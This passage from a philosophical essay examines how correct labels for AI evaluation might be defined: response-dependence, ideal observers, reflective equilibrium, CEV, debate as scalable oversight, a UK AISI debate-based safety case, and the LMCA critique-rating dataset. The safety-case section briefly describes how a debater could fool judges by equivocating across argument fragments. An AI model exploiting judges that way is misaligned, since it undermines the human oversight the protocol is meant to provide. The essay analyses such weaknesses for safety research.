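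Wright deletes the clause and lets people presume that there is no self-deception until they have evidence of it. If *S* sincerely claims an intention to go shopping and then spends the afternoon in bed, that is some evidence of self-deception. Without the clause, the general equation is false, since some people do deceive themselves. But Wright thinks it is reasonable a priori to believe any particular instance of it, such as one about Jones on a given day, when nothing suggests self-deception. *S*'s judgement then determines the intention by default, though later conduct can override it.

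This concession weakens the test a good deal. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, objects that Wright's defence would also show that truths about shape depend on judgement, although the distinction was supposed to separate shape from colour. The parallel might begin with the fact that people also presume, until they have evidence to the contrary, that a table is not changing shape while they walk round it. If a doubtful clause can become a presumption, the independence condition is easier to satisfy than it looked. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* also raises the question of whether the possibility of self-deception shows that there are facts about our intentions apart from what we think they are.

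Wright's moral example is the judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. To judge this well, *S* must examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no errors of logic or non-moral fact, and consider everything morally relevant. *S* must also be what Wright calls a "morally-suitable subject", someone with the right principles or sentiments. But which principles are right is a moral question, so this requirement violates independence. It also comes close to guaranteeing that *S* will be right, which violates substantiality. The requirement to consider everything morally relevant seems to have the same faults, since deciding what is relevant also takes moral judgement.

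On Wright's view, moral qualities are like neither colour nor shape, and comparing them with either does not help explain what they are. An object's shape is closely connected to its size, position and solidity, and people's perception of it has a causal explanation involving eyes and evolution. Wright finds no comparable connections or causal explanation for moral qualities.

### Johnston and Pettit

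Johnston introduced the term "response-dependence", and Wright's account covers the kind in which the response is a judgement. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general form, in which to have the attribute is to be disposed to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. The response could be a judgement, a sensation, a desire or a laugh. Most definitions of a label have much the same form, with an evaluator's output as the response.

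Johnston first applied the term "response-dependent" to concepts and later to properties. In the 1998 version, a property is response-dependent if it is necessary and knowable a priori that things have the property exactly when they are disposed to produce the response. To be red is then to be disposed to look red to certain people. This is a claim about what redness is, so it is a version of the constitutive reading.

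Philip Pettit's theory starts from similar equations but is more modest. People learn "red" from examples and apply it to things that look red. When they disagree, they look for a cause, such as coloured lighting or an eye disease, and learn to discount judgements made under its influence. Normal conditions are those that this practice does not rule out. Pettit thinks that the practice fixes which property "red" refers to, but leaves open what kind of property that is. It might be a disposition to look red, or a feature of surfaces that causes them to look red and would exist without us. Yates points out that this is not response-dependence in the usual sense.

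The difference matters for panels of raters who discuss their disagreements. On a view like Pettit's, discussion might fix what the raters mean by "strength" without making any particular rating correct, and they could all still be wrong about a difficult critique. In a joint paper with Frank Jackson, Pettit also allows that observers may fail to converge on any property, even in favourable conditions. A panel that never converged might share a word that stands for no single property.

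### The missing-explanation argument

Johnston came to doubt that ordinary concepts such as red are response-dependent at all. The argument, as Yates presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. If two statements are equivalent, necessarily and a priori, then putting one in place of the other in a true empirical explanation does not produce an absurd one.
2. Suppose that, necessarily and a priori, a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
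3. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.
4. By 1 and 2, we can replace "they are red" in 3. Some things would then be disposed to look red to such observers because they are disposed to look red to them.
5. That is absurd as an explanation, so the supposition in 2 is false.

Miller's earlier paper *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how the argument would apply to Euthyphro. If piety just is being loved by the gods, it is hard to say that they love an act because it is pious. The paper also applies the argument to Wright's account of intention.

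Miller rejects premise 1 because Wright does not claim that the two sides of his equations mean the same. Without sameness of meaning, there is less reason to expect an explanation to still hold when one side replaces the other. Yates is not persuaded, because "red" occurs on both sides of Wright's equation, on one of them within "judges that *x* is red". The equation therefore cannot spell out the meaning of "red" in other terms, and Yates finds it hard to see how anyone could then know the equation a priori. A defender of Wright might answer that knowing when to trust one's eyes is part of having the concept of red. Miller's reply depends on this answer, which needs an argument.

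Peter Menzies and Pettit accept premise 1 but find the question "Why is this disposed to look red?" ambiguous. It may ask why the object has the disposition, or why the object looks red when someone looks at it. They think premise 3 is plausible if it answers the second question. Substitution then gives the explanation that a thing looks red because it is disposed to look red, which is weak but not absurd. Johnston has replied that being able to sense a colour requires the stronger explanation. Yates adds that a disposition may not cause its own manifestation, so even the weak explanation could be false.

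Whether or not Johnston's argument works for colour, it suggests a useful test for labels: ask whether "they judged it so because it is so" explains anything. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* gives the nauseating as an example of a property for which it does not. Saying that someone felt sick because the food was nauseating hardly gives a causal explanation, so Johnston's argument does not count against treating the nauseating as response-dependent. But the three experts rejected the first Aunt Dahlia critique because it mistakes a report of a moral belief for a moral claim. This is a real explanation, and it would be lost if their ratings were what made the critique weak.

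### How a judgement can fix its own subject

Johnston has a further objection, aimed at Wright's use of judgements in particular:

1. *S*'s judgement that *x* is red can help determine which things are red only if it is a judgement about redness.
2. It is about redness only if the concept of red already has an extension (the set of things that fall under it) or some way of determining one.
3. If it does, the extension does not wait on *S*'s judgement.
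4. So judgements that things are red cannot be what determines which things are red.

Johnston sees two ways out. One is to use a response that does not involve the concept, such as a visual sensation. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* considers this unpromising, because few interesting concepts can be analysed in terms of such responses. The other is to give up one-way dependence and hold that the facts and our best opinions depend on each other. That is more plausible, but it no longer answers the original question of whether our responses determine the extension.

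Wright defends the account by saying that he never meant it to reduce redness to something else. *S* must understand the word "red", but can do so without knowing the colour of any particular object. That seems right about *S*'s knowledge, but Johnston's point is about what gives the judgement its content, and it is less clear that the defence answers it.

A panel of raters faces this difficulty in practice. If developers asked people to score critiques for "blimpness" and told them nothing else, the scores would not be judgements of anything. A rubric that explains the word excludes some scores, and the raters' verdicts can at most settle what it leaves open. Cooper and colleagues' rubric for strength leaves much of the choice between 0.3 and 0.4 to the raters, but their verdicts cannot make a critique strong if it misses its target altogether.

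Paul Boghossian's objection is narrower. To say that a fact depends on judgement is to say that judgements constitute it. Boghossian thinks this makes sense for what is chic or fashionable and less clearly for colour, but is impossible for mental content, meaning what our beliefs and other mental states are about:

1. Suppose that judgements constitute all facts about mental content.
2. A judgement can constitute something only if it has a content of its own.
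3. That content is itself a fact about mental content, and it must be in place before the judgement can constitute anything.
4. So judgements do not constitute all facts about mental content.

The argument is strongest for belief, since judgements are beliefs or something very like them. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* observes that Boghossian seems to extend it to intentions and desires without a separate argument. Wright could perhaps hold that a person's beliefs about their intentions constitute those intentions, while something else gives the beliefs their content. But it would be odd if belief alone worked differently. Yates describes a related criticism by Alex Byrne of the view that what people believe depends on what an interpreter would say they believe. The interpreter has beliefs too, so the circularity is in the facts as well as the wording.

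This objection does not apply to most labels. For example, the content of raters' judgements about a critique's strength does not depend on how strong the critique is. The objection would matter for someone who held that what any person believes, annotators included, is whatever annotators would say that person believes.

### Funny to this audience

Suppose that developers want to label jokes by whether they are funny to a particular audience. Wright considers an equation on which a thing is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse most people, or normal people, in suitable circumstances. A provisional version for one audience might be:

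> If the members of this audience are sober and attentive, speak the language well, and hear the joke once and in full, then it is funny to this audience if and only if it amuses most of them.

The response here is amusement rather than a judgement. This avoids Johnston's difficulty about concepts because, as Wright notes, one can be amused without having the concept of humour.

The equation looks a priori. Someone who granted that a joke had amused nearly everyone present, but denied that it was funny to them, would seem to have misunderstood the phrase "funny to them". The word "funny" on its own is different, because Wright thinks that judgements of what is funny can be plainly wrong. He remarks that there is nothing funny about what happened at Chernobyl. On his view, if a room full of people laughed at a joke about it, the joke would be funny to them but still not be funny.

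The conditions are also definite, provided that nobody adds "and are in the right mood", because the right mood probably means the mood in which the audience laughs at funny jokes. Hearing the joke only once matters because of the chameleon problem. If the audience had to hear it five times to be sure of their verdict, it would have stopped being funny by the end.

None of the conditions presupposes which jokes are funny to this audience. The extremal condition also seems to be met, because the audience's amusement seems to make the label correct. Features of the joke, such as its timing, help to explain the laughter, but a joke with perfect timing that left this audience cold would not be funny to them. People can hardly be wrong about their own amusement, just as they can hardly be wrong about their own pain, but that explains how they know that they are amused, and the label concerns the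 joke.

The scores that audience members write on a form afterwards are only fallible evidence of amusement, because people who laughed may give a low score if the joke embarrassed them. An AI judge that reads the script in advance is predicting whether people will be amused. Wright says much the same about people who judge that an imagined situation would be funny, because they have to withdraw that judgement if the situation comes about and nobody is amused.

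### Clear to a careful reader

Let *C* be the condition that a reader who knows the language reads a text once, without skipping or hurrying. The provisional equation would then be that, if *C* holds, the text is clear to the reader if and only if the reader judges it clear. The conditions in *C* are substantial, since they describe only how the reader reads.

The equation is not a priori, and it is probably false. Consider a notice that reads "Closed Monday and Tuesday afternoon". One careful reader takes it to mean that the office is closed all day on Monday, but the manager meant that it is closed on both afternoons. The reader judges the notice clear but has misunderstood it without noticing, so it was not clear to that reader. We could find this out by asking the reader whether the office is open on Monday morning. Such questions test clarity without relying on the reader's judgement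 of it, just as a ruler tests shape without relying on how the shape looks. Researchers would have to measure how often readers who feel that they have understood a text can answer questions about it correctly.

It is sensible to treat readers' reports as Wright treats intention, and presume that readers have understood unless there is evidence that they have not. But this does not meet the extremal condition. We trust the reports because people often notice when they are lost, so the reports track understanding.

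Whether a text *seems* clear on a careful reading is a different property, and it does appear to depend on the reader's judgement. The reader who misunderstood the notice labelled that property correctly. A publisher who wants to know which paragraphs put readers off may need only this label. But the author of instructions for taking a medicine needs to know whether readers have understood them, and a reader can misunderstand instructions and still judge them clear.

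### Refutes the argument

The natural conditions for judging a refutation are that *S* has philosophical training, has read both the argument and the critique, and has thought about them for an hour. These conditions are definite and presuppose nothing about which critiques succeed. But the equation is not a priori, because someone could meet all of them and still be taken in by a bad critique. Nothing in the concept of refutation rules this out. We may learn from experience that such people are usually right, just as we learn that looking carefully usually gives the same answer as a ruler.

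To make the equation a priori, one would have to strengthen the conditions, perhaps by requiring that *S* make no mistakes in reasoning. But when *S* judges whether a critique refutes an argument, accepting a critique that fails would be such a mistake. The requirement therefore guarantees the right verdict, which violates substantiality. One could instead list particular mistakes that *S* must not make, such as confusing a report of a moral belief with a moral claim. This is more definite, but the confusion belongs on the list only because a critique that rests on it does not refute its target. The list therefore presupposes facts about refutation, which violates independence. Requiring that *S* be a good judge of arguments has the same problem as Wright's morally suitable subject.

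Piazza worries that substantiality and independence may conflict in this way for every subject. The worry arises from John Divers and Miller's proposal, which Piazza rejects, that arithmetical truth depends on what mathematicians would judge in the best conditions. Piazza still thinks some subjects could meet both conditions, and the example of the joke illustrates how they might. We can describe an attentive audience without mentioning what is funny, but it is much harder to describe flawless reasoning about an argument without mentioning which objections work.

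A verdict that a critique refutes an argument is therefore only evidence that it does, even when the best available judges reach it in good conditions. If the critique alleges that the argument is invalid, judges can often check this decisively, for example by finding a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. There may be no such check for a critique that rests on an intuition, such as the one about freedom and money. The strength of such a critique may resemble the moral qualities in Wright's account, which best judgement does not determine and which nobody has found a way to measure as a ruler measures length.

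## Defining the correct answer by ideal observers or ideal reflection

Philosophers who met this problem in ethics often defined the right answer as the verdict of an idealised judge. The judge may be someone better informed and less biased than any real person, or real people given more time to think than anyone has. Such a definition is trivial if the description of the judge includes being right.

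### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known version comes from Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Roughly, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer has six traits:

- omniscience about non-ethical facts, such as what everyone intended and what each alternative would have led to;
- omnipercipience, the ability to imagine all these facts as vividly as if witnessing them;
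- disinterestedness, or having no stake in how any particular person or group fares;
- dispassion, or having no love, jealousy or hatred towards particular people;
- consistency, which means always reacting in the same way to the same act;
- normality in all other respects.

Firth limits the observer's omniscience to non-ethical facts because the definition would otherwise be circular. If the observer also knew which acts were right, "right" would mean "approved by someone who knows what is right", which is as trivial as defining the correct label as the one an accurate evaluator would give. Calling the observer virtuous would also make the definition circular. Even "impartial" can sound like moral praise, so Firth defines it psychologically, as a lack of certain interests and emotions.

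The philosopher Jason Kawall stresses that acts are right because ideal observers favour them, and that the observers do not merely detect a rightness the acts already have. This is the constitutive reading applied to morality, so the choice of the observers' traits matters a great deal. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, makes the observer benevolent. This keeps moral terms out of the definition if benevolence means wanting people to get what they want, but probably not if it means wanting what is good for them.

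Firth's observer could also rate critiques, provided that its omniscience excludes facts about how strong they are. For the first Aunt Dahlia critique, the permitted facts nearly determine the rating, because they include the fact that premise 1 only reports a belief. They determine much less for the critique about freedom and money. The observer knows everything about the two people without legs, but its rating still depends on whether it finds the difference between them absurd. The label then depends on the observer's normality, the vaguest trait on Firth's list.

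### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described a process that ordinary people can at least begin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from considered judgements and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until the principles and judgements agree.

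In the argument about freedom, the principle is that only active interference makes people less free. This conflicts with the judgement that someone born without legs is no freer to walk than someone whose government removed their legs. To keep the judgement, a person has to change the principle, but if they find the principle compelling enough, they may instead accept the odd result that the person born without legs is freer.

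Considered judgements are those that people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right decision. Rawls's examples make this more than a "whatever it takes" condition. The person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain from the result. Rawls would also discard judgements made with little confidence. Some philosophers would exclude unjustified beliefs from the start as well. Most defenders of the method refuse, because they think the process should help decide what counts as justified.

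In narrow reflective equilibrium, people find principles that match their initial judgements and make only minor changes. Wide reflective equilibrium requires them to consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of this "impossibly demanding", and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. Rawls offered wide reflective equilibrium as a method, but one can use it to define the correct label as the one a rater would give after reaching it.

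### Reflection as a target for AI

Proposals of this kind entered AI research as ways of specifying what a very capable system should aim for. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky gives an example in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post about the idea. Someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An AI with an accurate model of this person would predict that they will choose the bleach. If the AI can separate the person's values from their beliefs, it can replace the false belief with its own true one, rerun the model and find that the person wants water.

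Nick Bostrom calls such strategies indirect normativity, because designers specify a process for finding out what is valuable instead of listing valuable things. Paul Christiano worked out a formal version in 2012, which begins with a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, based on recorded data. It then defines what would happen if that person could reflect in a simulated environment for as long as they liked, with unlimited computing power and the help of copies of themselves. The person then outputs a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the AI's goal is to achieve outcomes that score highly. Nobody could run this simulation, so the AI would have to reason about its result, much as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to write down.

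### Empty definitions and definitions that nobody can compute

Such a definition can be useless because it has no content or because nobody can work out what it implies. People who dismiss all such definitions as useless can miss this difference, which Yudkowsky's comment illustrates with chess. A programmer wants a chess program to make good moves, and a philosophy student advises that a good move is wise and highly informed and will not later turn out to be bad. This advice is empty because it is equally true of good moves in any other game.

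The rules of chess allow a much better definition, which one can write out for White as follows:

1. A position in which Black is checkmated is won for White.
2. A position with White to move is won for White if at least one legal move leads to a position that is won for White.
3. A position with Black to move is won for White if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a position that is won for White.
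4. No other position is won for White.

A winning move for White is then a move to a position that is won for White. With enough time, a computer could apply this definition to any position. In practice it cannot, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. The definition is still substantive, because it does not mention good judgement and it excludes answers that strong players have defended. For more than a century, chess experts believed that a king and knight could often hold out against a king and two bishops. In the 1980s a computer worked through every position with those pieces and found that the bishops usually win. By this definition, the experts had been wrong even when nobody could show it.

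Unlike the student's advice, a definition like this also gives programmers something to approximate, for example by searching a few moves ahead. Christiano's definition is like the chess definition in this respect, since its mathematics leaves nothing to opinion. Less formal appeals to "long reflection" have a further problem. If nobody specifies how long people reflect, what they read or whom they talk to, there may be no fact about what they would conclude, and more computing power would not change that.

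### Debate and the human oracle

Debate is a technique for reaching a verdict that would take too much work to reach directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judges the result. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) start with the example of an AI system that drafts laws and contracts. They want every passage to be correct, "where correctness is defined by human judgement", but experts do not have time to read everything it writes.

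Their model represents human judgement as an oracle *O*, a black box that receives a question and returns 0 or 1. A procedure *M* works through a problem step by step and may consult *O* on the way. In the simplest case, where *O* always answers the same question in the same way, the correct answer to a yes-or-no question *x* is defined like this:

> The answer to *x* is yes if and only if *M*, consulting *O*, outputs 1 on *x*.

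Suppose that *x* is the question of whether a contract of 1,000 clauses is in order, and *M* requires a human judgement on every clause. In a debate, one AI system can present a record of the whole check and its opponent can point to a step it disputes, so a human needs to judge only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough, however many steps *M* takes. If *M* takes *T* steps, the system defending the correct answer needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They conclude that if people could verify a solution by "extremely extensive human reflection", they can also verify it through debate with a small amount of judgement. This requires reasoning in a form that people could have checked step by step.

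The theorem makes the definition easier to apply but does not change which answers count as correct. If people regularly misread a certain kind of clause, *O* returns 1 for it, *M* approves the contract, and "yes" is correct by definition, so the system that defends the misreading deserves to win. The proof for unvarying judgements works for any *O*, whether its judgements are good or bad, so it cannot show that human judgement is a good standard. Human judgement is a fairly plausible standard for contracts, since a contract's legal effect depends largely on how a court would read it, although the raters are not the court. It is a much less plausible standard for whether a bridge will stand.

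### Ideal judges who disagree

Firth's definition requires that *every* ideal observer would approve. But two observers with all six traits might disagree about the critique about freedom. One might find it absurd that a person's freedom should depend on how they lost the use of their legs, and rate the critique 0.8. The other might see nothing absurd in it and rate the critique 0.3. Ideal observers would then not all give the same rating, so the critique would have no correct label. Firth could exclude one observer by adding a trait, but "has sound intuitions about freedom" would make the definition trivial, and an arbitrary trait would be hard to defend.

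Reflective equilibrium allows similar disagreement. Principles and theories affect the outcome only when they persuade the person reflecting, so two people who start from different judgements, or find different arguments persuasive, can reach different but coherent views. Most writers on the method accept that later judgements can override initial ones, and some allow for something like a conversion. People can therefore abandon bad initial judgements, but they will not necessarily all reach the same views.

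Yudkowsky included "coherent" in the name CEV because he expected some wishes to conflict. The philosopher David Sobel has objected that even one person may have several idealized selves who want different things. In reply, Yudkowsky points to Bostrom's proposal to represent the possible sets of wishes in a kind of parliament. Another commenter asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept it as a final answer to conflicts between persons. A parliament always produces a result, but that result depends on the voting rules and on how many seats each view gets, which somebody has to choose.

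### Information that changes the judge

Full-information theories hold that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew everything about your options, including what it would be like to live each of them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach "unworkable". In one of his examples, an adviser who wants to compare all your possible first kisses has to know what each would be like. But after a few kisses, the adviser can no longer experience one as someone who has never been kissed would.

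Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed adviser might have no standpoint from which to compare lives. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reviews the argument. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of great sympathy for other people and one of "resolute obtuseness" is partly a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati adds that you might not care what such an adviser wants. If you hate chocolate, an imaginary version of you being obsessed with it gives you no reason to order chocolate pie.

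Norlin replies that Rosati raises difficult problems for the adviser without showing that such a person is impossible. The objections also apply only if the adviser knows everything, and a theory could instead require that people know all they are capable of knowing. Yudkowsky argues that an idealized judge should not relive every life at full strength, because a judge who fully shared a heroin addict's cravings would recommend heroin. He thinks the judge should use your present values to assess a model of each life, but admits he has no good idea how something could value conscious experiences without having any itself.

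The distortion also affects labels. A reader who knows everything knows what the manager meant by "Closed Monday and Tuesday afternoon", so the notice is perfectly clear to that reader. In his version of the full-information theory, Peter Railton asks what your informed self would want *you* to want. Researchers could similarly get the right label by asking whether the ideal reader would call the notice clear *to ordinary readers*. But the ideal reader would answer by knowing how many ordinary readers misunderstand the notice, and researchers could define clarity by that number without mentioning an ideal reader.

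The strength of a critique raises a similar difficulty, because Cooper and colleagues' rubric defines it by the critique's effect on someone who had found the attacked claims compelling. An observer who already knows every objection to those claims may be unable to find them compelling, or to be moved by an objection as if it were new.

### Why idealize?

Even if ideal judges existed and agreed, one could ask why their verdicts should count for more than anyone else's. David Enoch asked this in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel summarizes and answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Enoch compares the judge to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time does not depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show the time correctly. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch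 wrong, and this reason for charging it would disappear.

The same goes for a definition on which the correct rating is what a panel would give after a week's study. The natural reason for allowing a week is that people make fewer mistakes when they have more time. On the constitutive reading, however, the panel's rating after a week is what makes a rating correct, so the week can't be justified by saying that it brings the panel closer to the correct rating. Enoch considers the answer that idealized verdicts fit our convictions better than actual ones. He replies that many theories could be made to fit, so the idealization looks ad hoc unless the theory has something else in its favour.

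Sobel doubts that anyone adopted idealization in order to get answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, and if so, idealization would be a poor way to rig the results. Sobel's own rationale comes from a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order so that the taster responds to the flavour itself and not to leftover toothpaste. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or thinking that there is a right one to like. The facts the taster has to get right are about what each flavour is like. Similarly, Sobel argues, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is.

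This answer seems to justify some features of a panel's work. A rater who has misread a critique is not responding to the critique as it is, and we can say so without assuming how strong the critique is. It is harder to see how the answer justifies the rest of the week, since by Tuesday the raters know exactly what the critique says, and they spend the remaining days looking for mistakes in their own reasoning. A defender of the constitutive reading could say that people care more about their settled opinions than their hasty ones. That may be true, but surely part of the reason is that they expect settled opinions to be right more often.

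Enoch disputed this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but had already conceded that the original argument does not refute theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value. Developers could likewise announce that "strength" will mean whatever the panel says after a week. They would then need to explain to users why this new property is worth measuring.

The objection does not apply to people who idealize judges to learn about something other than the judges' own verdicts. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes CEV this way, as an attempt to approximate the good rather than define it. Anyone who takes this view can give Enoch's natural reason for idealizing the judges, but has to show that the idealized judges are reliable.

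### A safety case that needs good human input

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one to two weeks of human work in each 12-hour run. Developers train the agent by debate to give correct answers, and the argument allows for a small proportion of errors.

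Because the researchers cannot check most of the agent's answers directly, they imagine a process, also called *M*, that produces every possible argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judging every path through them. If each claim had ten possible replies and debates went ten replies deep, there would be ten billion paths. A debate follows only one of these paths, but it can still give evidence about the answer, just as a single game of Go gives evidence of which player is better.

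*M* is another substantive standard that nobody can compute in practice. But UK AISI does not define the correct answer as *M*'s output. It claims that the trained system's answers match those of a slightly altered *M*, and that such answers are true for most tasks. The second claim would need no evidence if human judgement defined correctness, as it does in the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Here it is an assumption that could be false. For example, a debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only one part at a time would not notice.

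The claim depends on what UK AISI calls good human input. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out during training, but systematic ones will not, so the safety case requires a limit on systematic human error "with respect to reality". In mathematics, researchers can compare human judgements with known answers, though people who judge proofs well may not judge research plans well. In areas without known answers, researchers can check whether the judgements look reasonable and whether they show familiar biases, but this would miss biases that nobody has noticed. Nobody knows how small the systematic error must be, either. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and says that current techniques do not support a strong argument.

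### Human judgement and Newtonian physics

In the forum discussion below the safety case, Wei Dai, who has written about how people make progress in philosophy, worried that debates would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered before. People handle such questions by philosophical reasoning, which is slow. They often accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggested that formal theories could replace some of this reasoning. Dai answered that formal solutions to philosophical problems tend to look good at first and then turn out to be flawed.

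Irving replied that Newtonian physics is also wrong but still works across a large domain. Dai responded by imagining an AI built by debate in which Newton's theory, instead of human judgement, settled every question about physics. Dai thought the result would be disastrous, especially if anyone were trying to exploit the errors.

Irving answered that physicists knew something about the limits of Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics, because they knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested it. Debaters could likewise argue that a question lies outside the range in which human judgement is trustworthy, and the system would then decline to answer. Declining would limit what people could learn from an AI that had found the better theory. Irving accepted that this approach would work only if lacking perfect answers does not harm people too severely.

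Both sides of this exchange assume the evidential reading. Newton's theory is wrong because planets do not move exactly as it predicts, and astronomers measured the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it. If correctness meant agreement with Newton's theory, that discrepancy could not have been evidence against it. It is hard to find similar evidence for testing philosophical judgements. Irving mentions specific games on which older theories of rational choice fail, but the evidence that they fail is largely that people judge the recommended choices to be bad. Conflicts among judgements can show that something is wrong, but they are less useful for detecting an error that everyone makes consistently.

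Another commenter thought that the discussion was conflating questions whose true answers take a lot of computation to find with questions that have no true answer until people deliberate and decide what they want. The commenter put ethics and the theory of rational choice in the second group, and thought that debate should be used for the first. The safety case tries to do this by restricting the agent to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. But UK AISI suggests checking, among other things, whether the agent's papers are informative, which is partly a judgement of quality.

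## Defining the correct label by what named experts say

Researchers can question real experts, unlike an ideal observer. LMCA, the dataset that contains the critiques about Aunt Dahlia, approval voting and freedom, takes its labels from a few named people. A definition based on their ratings is substantive, but it is less clear whether the ratings make a label correct or are only evidence that it is correct.

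### Why LMCA rates arguments

Cooper and colleagues built the dataset for what they call conceptual questions. Nobody can realistically look up the answers to these questions, and there is no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress by considering arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, while whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not. Some subjects contain both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. For example, which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of properties is inconsistent is a mathematical one.

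For testing an AI on conceptual questions, Cooper and colleagues think that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, especially in context. Experts disagree about whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, for example, and nobody can show who is right. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it has trouble with infinite amounts of happiness. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that this is a sensible objection, that it barely matters if Alice was discussing only finite cases, and that an attack on judging acts solely by their consequences would be more central.

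Rating arguments sometimes requires taking a side in the big debates. If a position rests entirely on the claim that God exists, and the critique simply denies it, raters have to take a view on whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that raters disagreed much more often about what a text meant than about such debates.

### What the seven scores mean

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

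| Score | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a reader who makes an effort can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
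| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Strength, as defined earlier, concerns confidence in the attacked claims. Centrality is the share of confidence in the whole position that would disappear if those claims were refuted. In one of the rubric's examples, a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would reduce this to 50%, a third lower, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33.

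Now suppose the critique only halves the reader's confidence in X, so its strength is 0.5. Strength times centrality is then about 0.17. This matches a direct calculation, in which confidence in X falls to 25% and confidence in Z falls from 75% to 62.5%, a loss of one sixth.

The product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either rating alone, because raters can reasonably disagree about which claim a critique attacks. Emery Cooper gave the critique of approval voting 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters or score models.

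Other rules settle matters that expertise alone would leave open. If a position has two equally plausible meanings and the critique refutes only one of them, the critique gets a very low score. Raters must imagine that they have never thought of the critique before, however obvious it seems to them. But a point counts for little if anyone who held the position would already know it. The rubric calls such a point "priced in". Without these rules, two equally good philosophers could give the same critique very different scores because they were answering different questions.

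### Who rated what

The version of LMCA in the September 2025 paper has 442 positions, 951 critiques of those positions and 1,458 ratings of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, Caspar Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

In the August 2026 version, Cooper and colleagues report 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and Oesterheld rated those 16. There are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so at least 782 arguments have a single rating.

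Emery Cooper is the only named expert for more than half of the dataset. If the correct label is defined as what the named experts say, any rating Cooper gave those arguments is correct. Most people would want some evidence that other experts would have rated them similarly.

### The rating test

Cooper and colleagues collected such evidence with their test set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52 critiques, Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. The raters did not see each other's ratings at first, and Emery Cooper did not know which critiques were in the test. The raters then met to discuss their disagreements and revised their ratings where they found reason to.

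The researchers compare two sets of ratings by calculating a loss, which is 0 for a perfect match. The loss gives a weight of 50% to the difference in overall scores, 20% to the difference in strength times centrality, 10% each to the differences in correctness and clarity, and 5% each to the differences in dead weight and single issue. Opus 4's rating of the first Aunt Dahlia critique has a loss of 0.73 against Emery Cooper's.

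| Ratings of the test set | Average loss against the raters' final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

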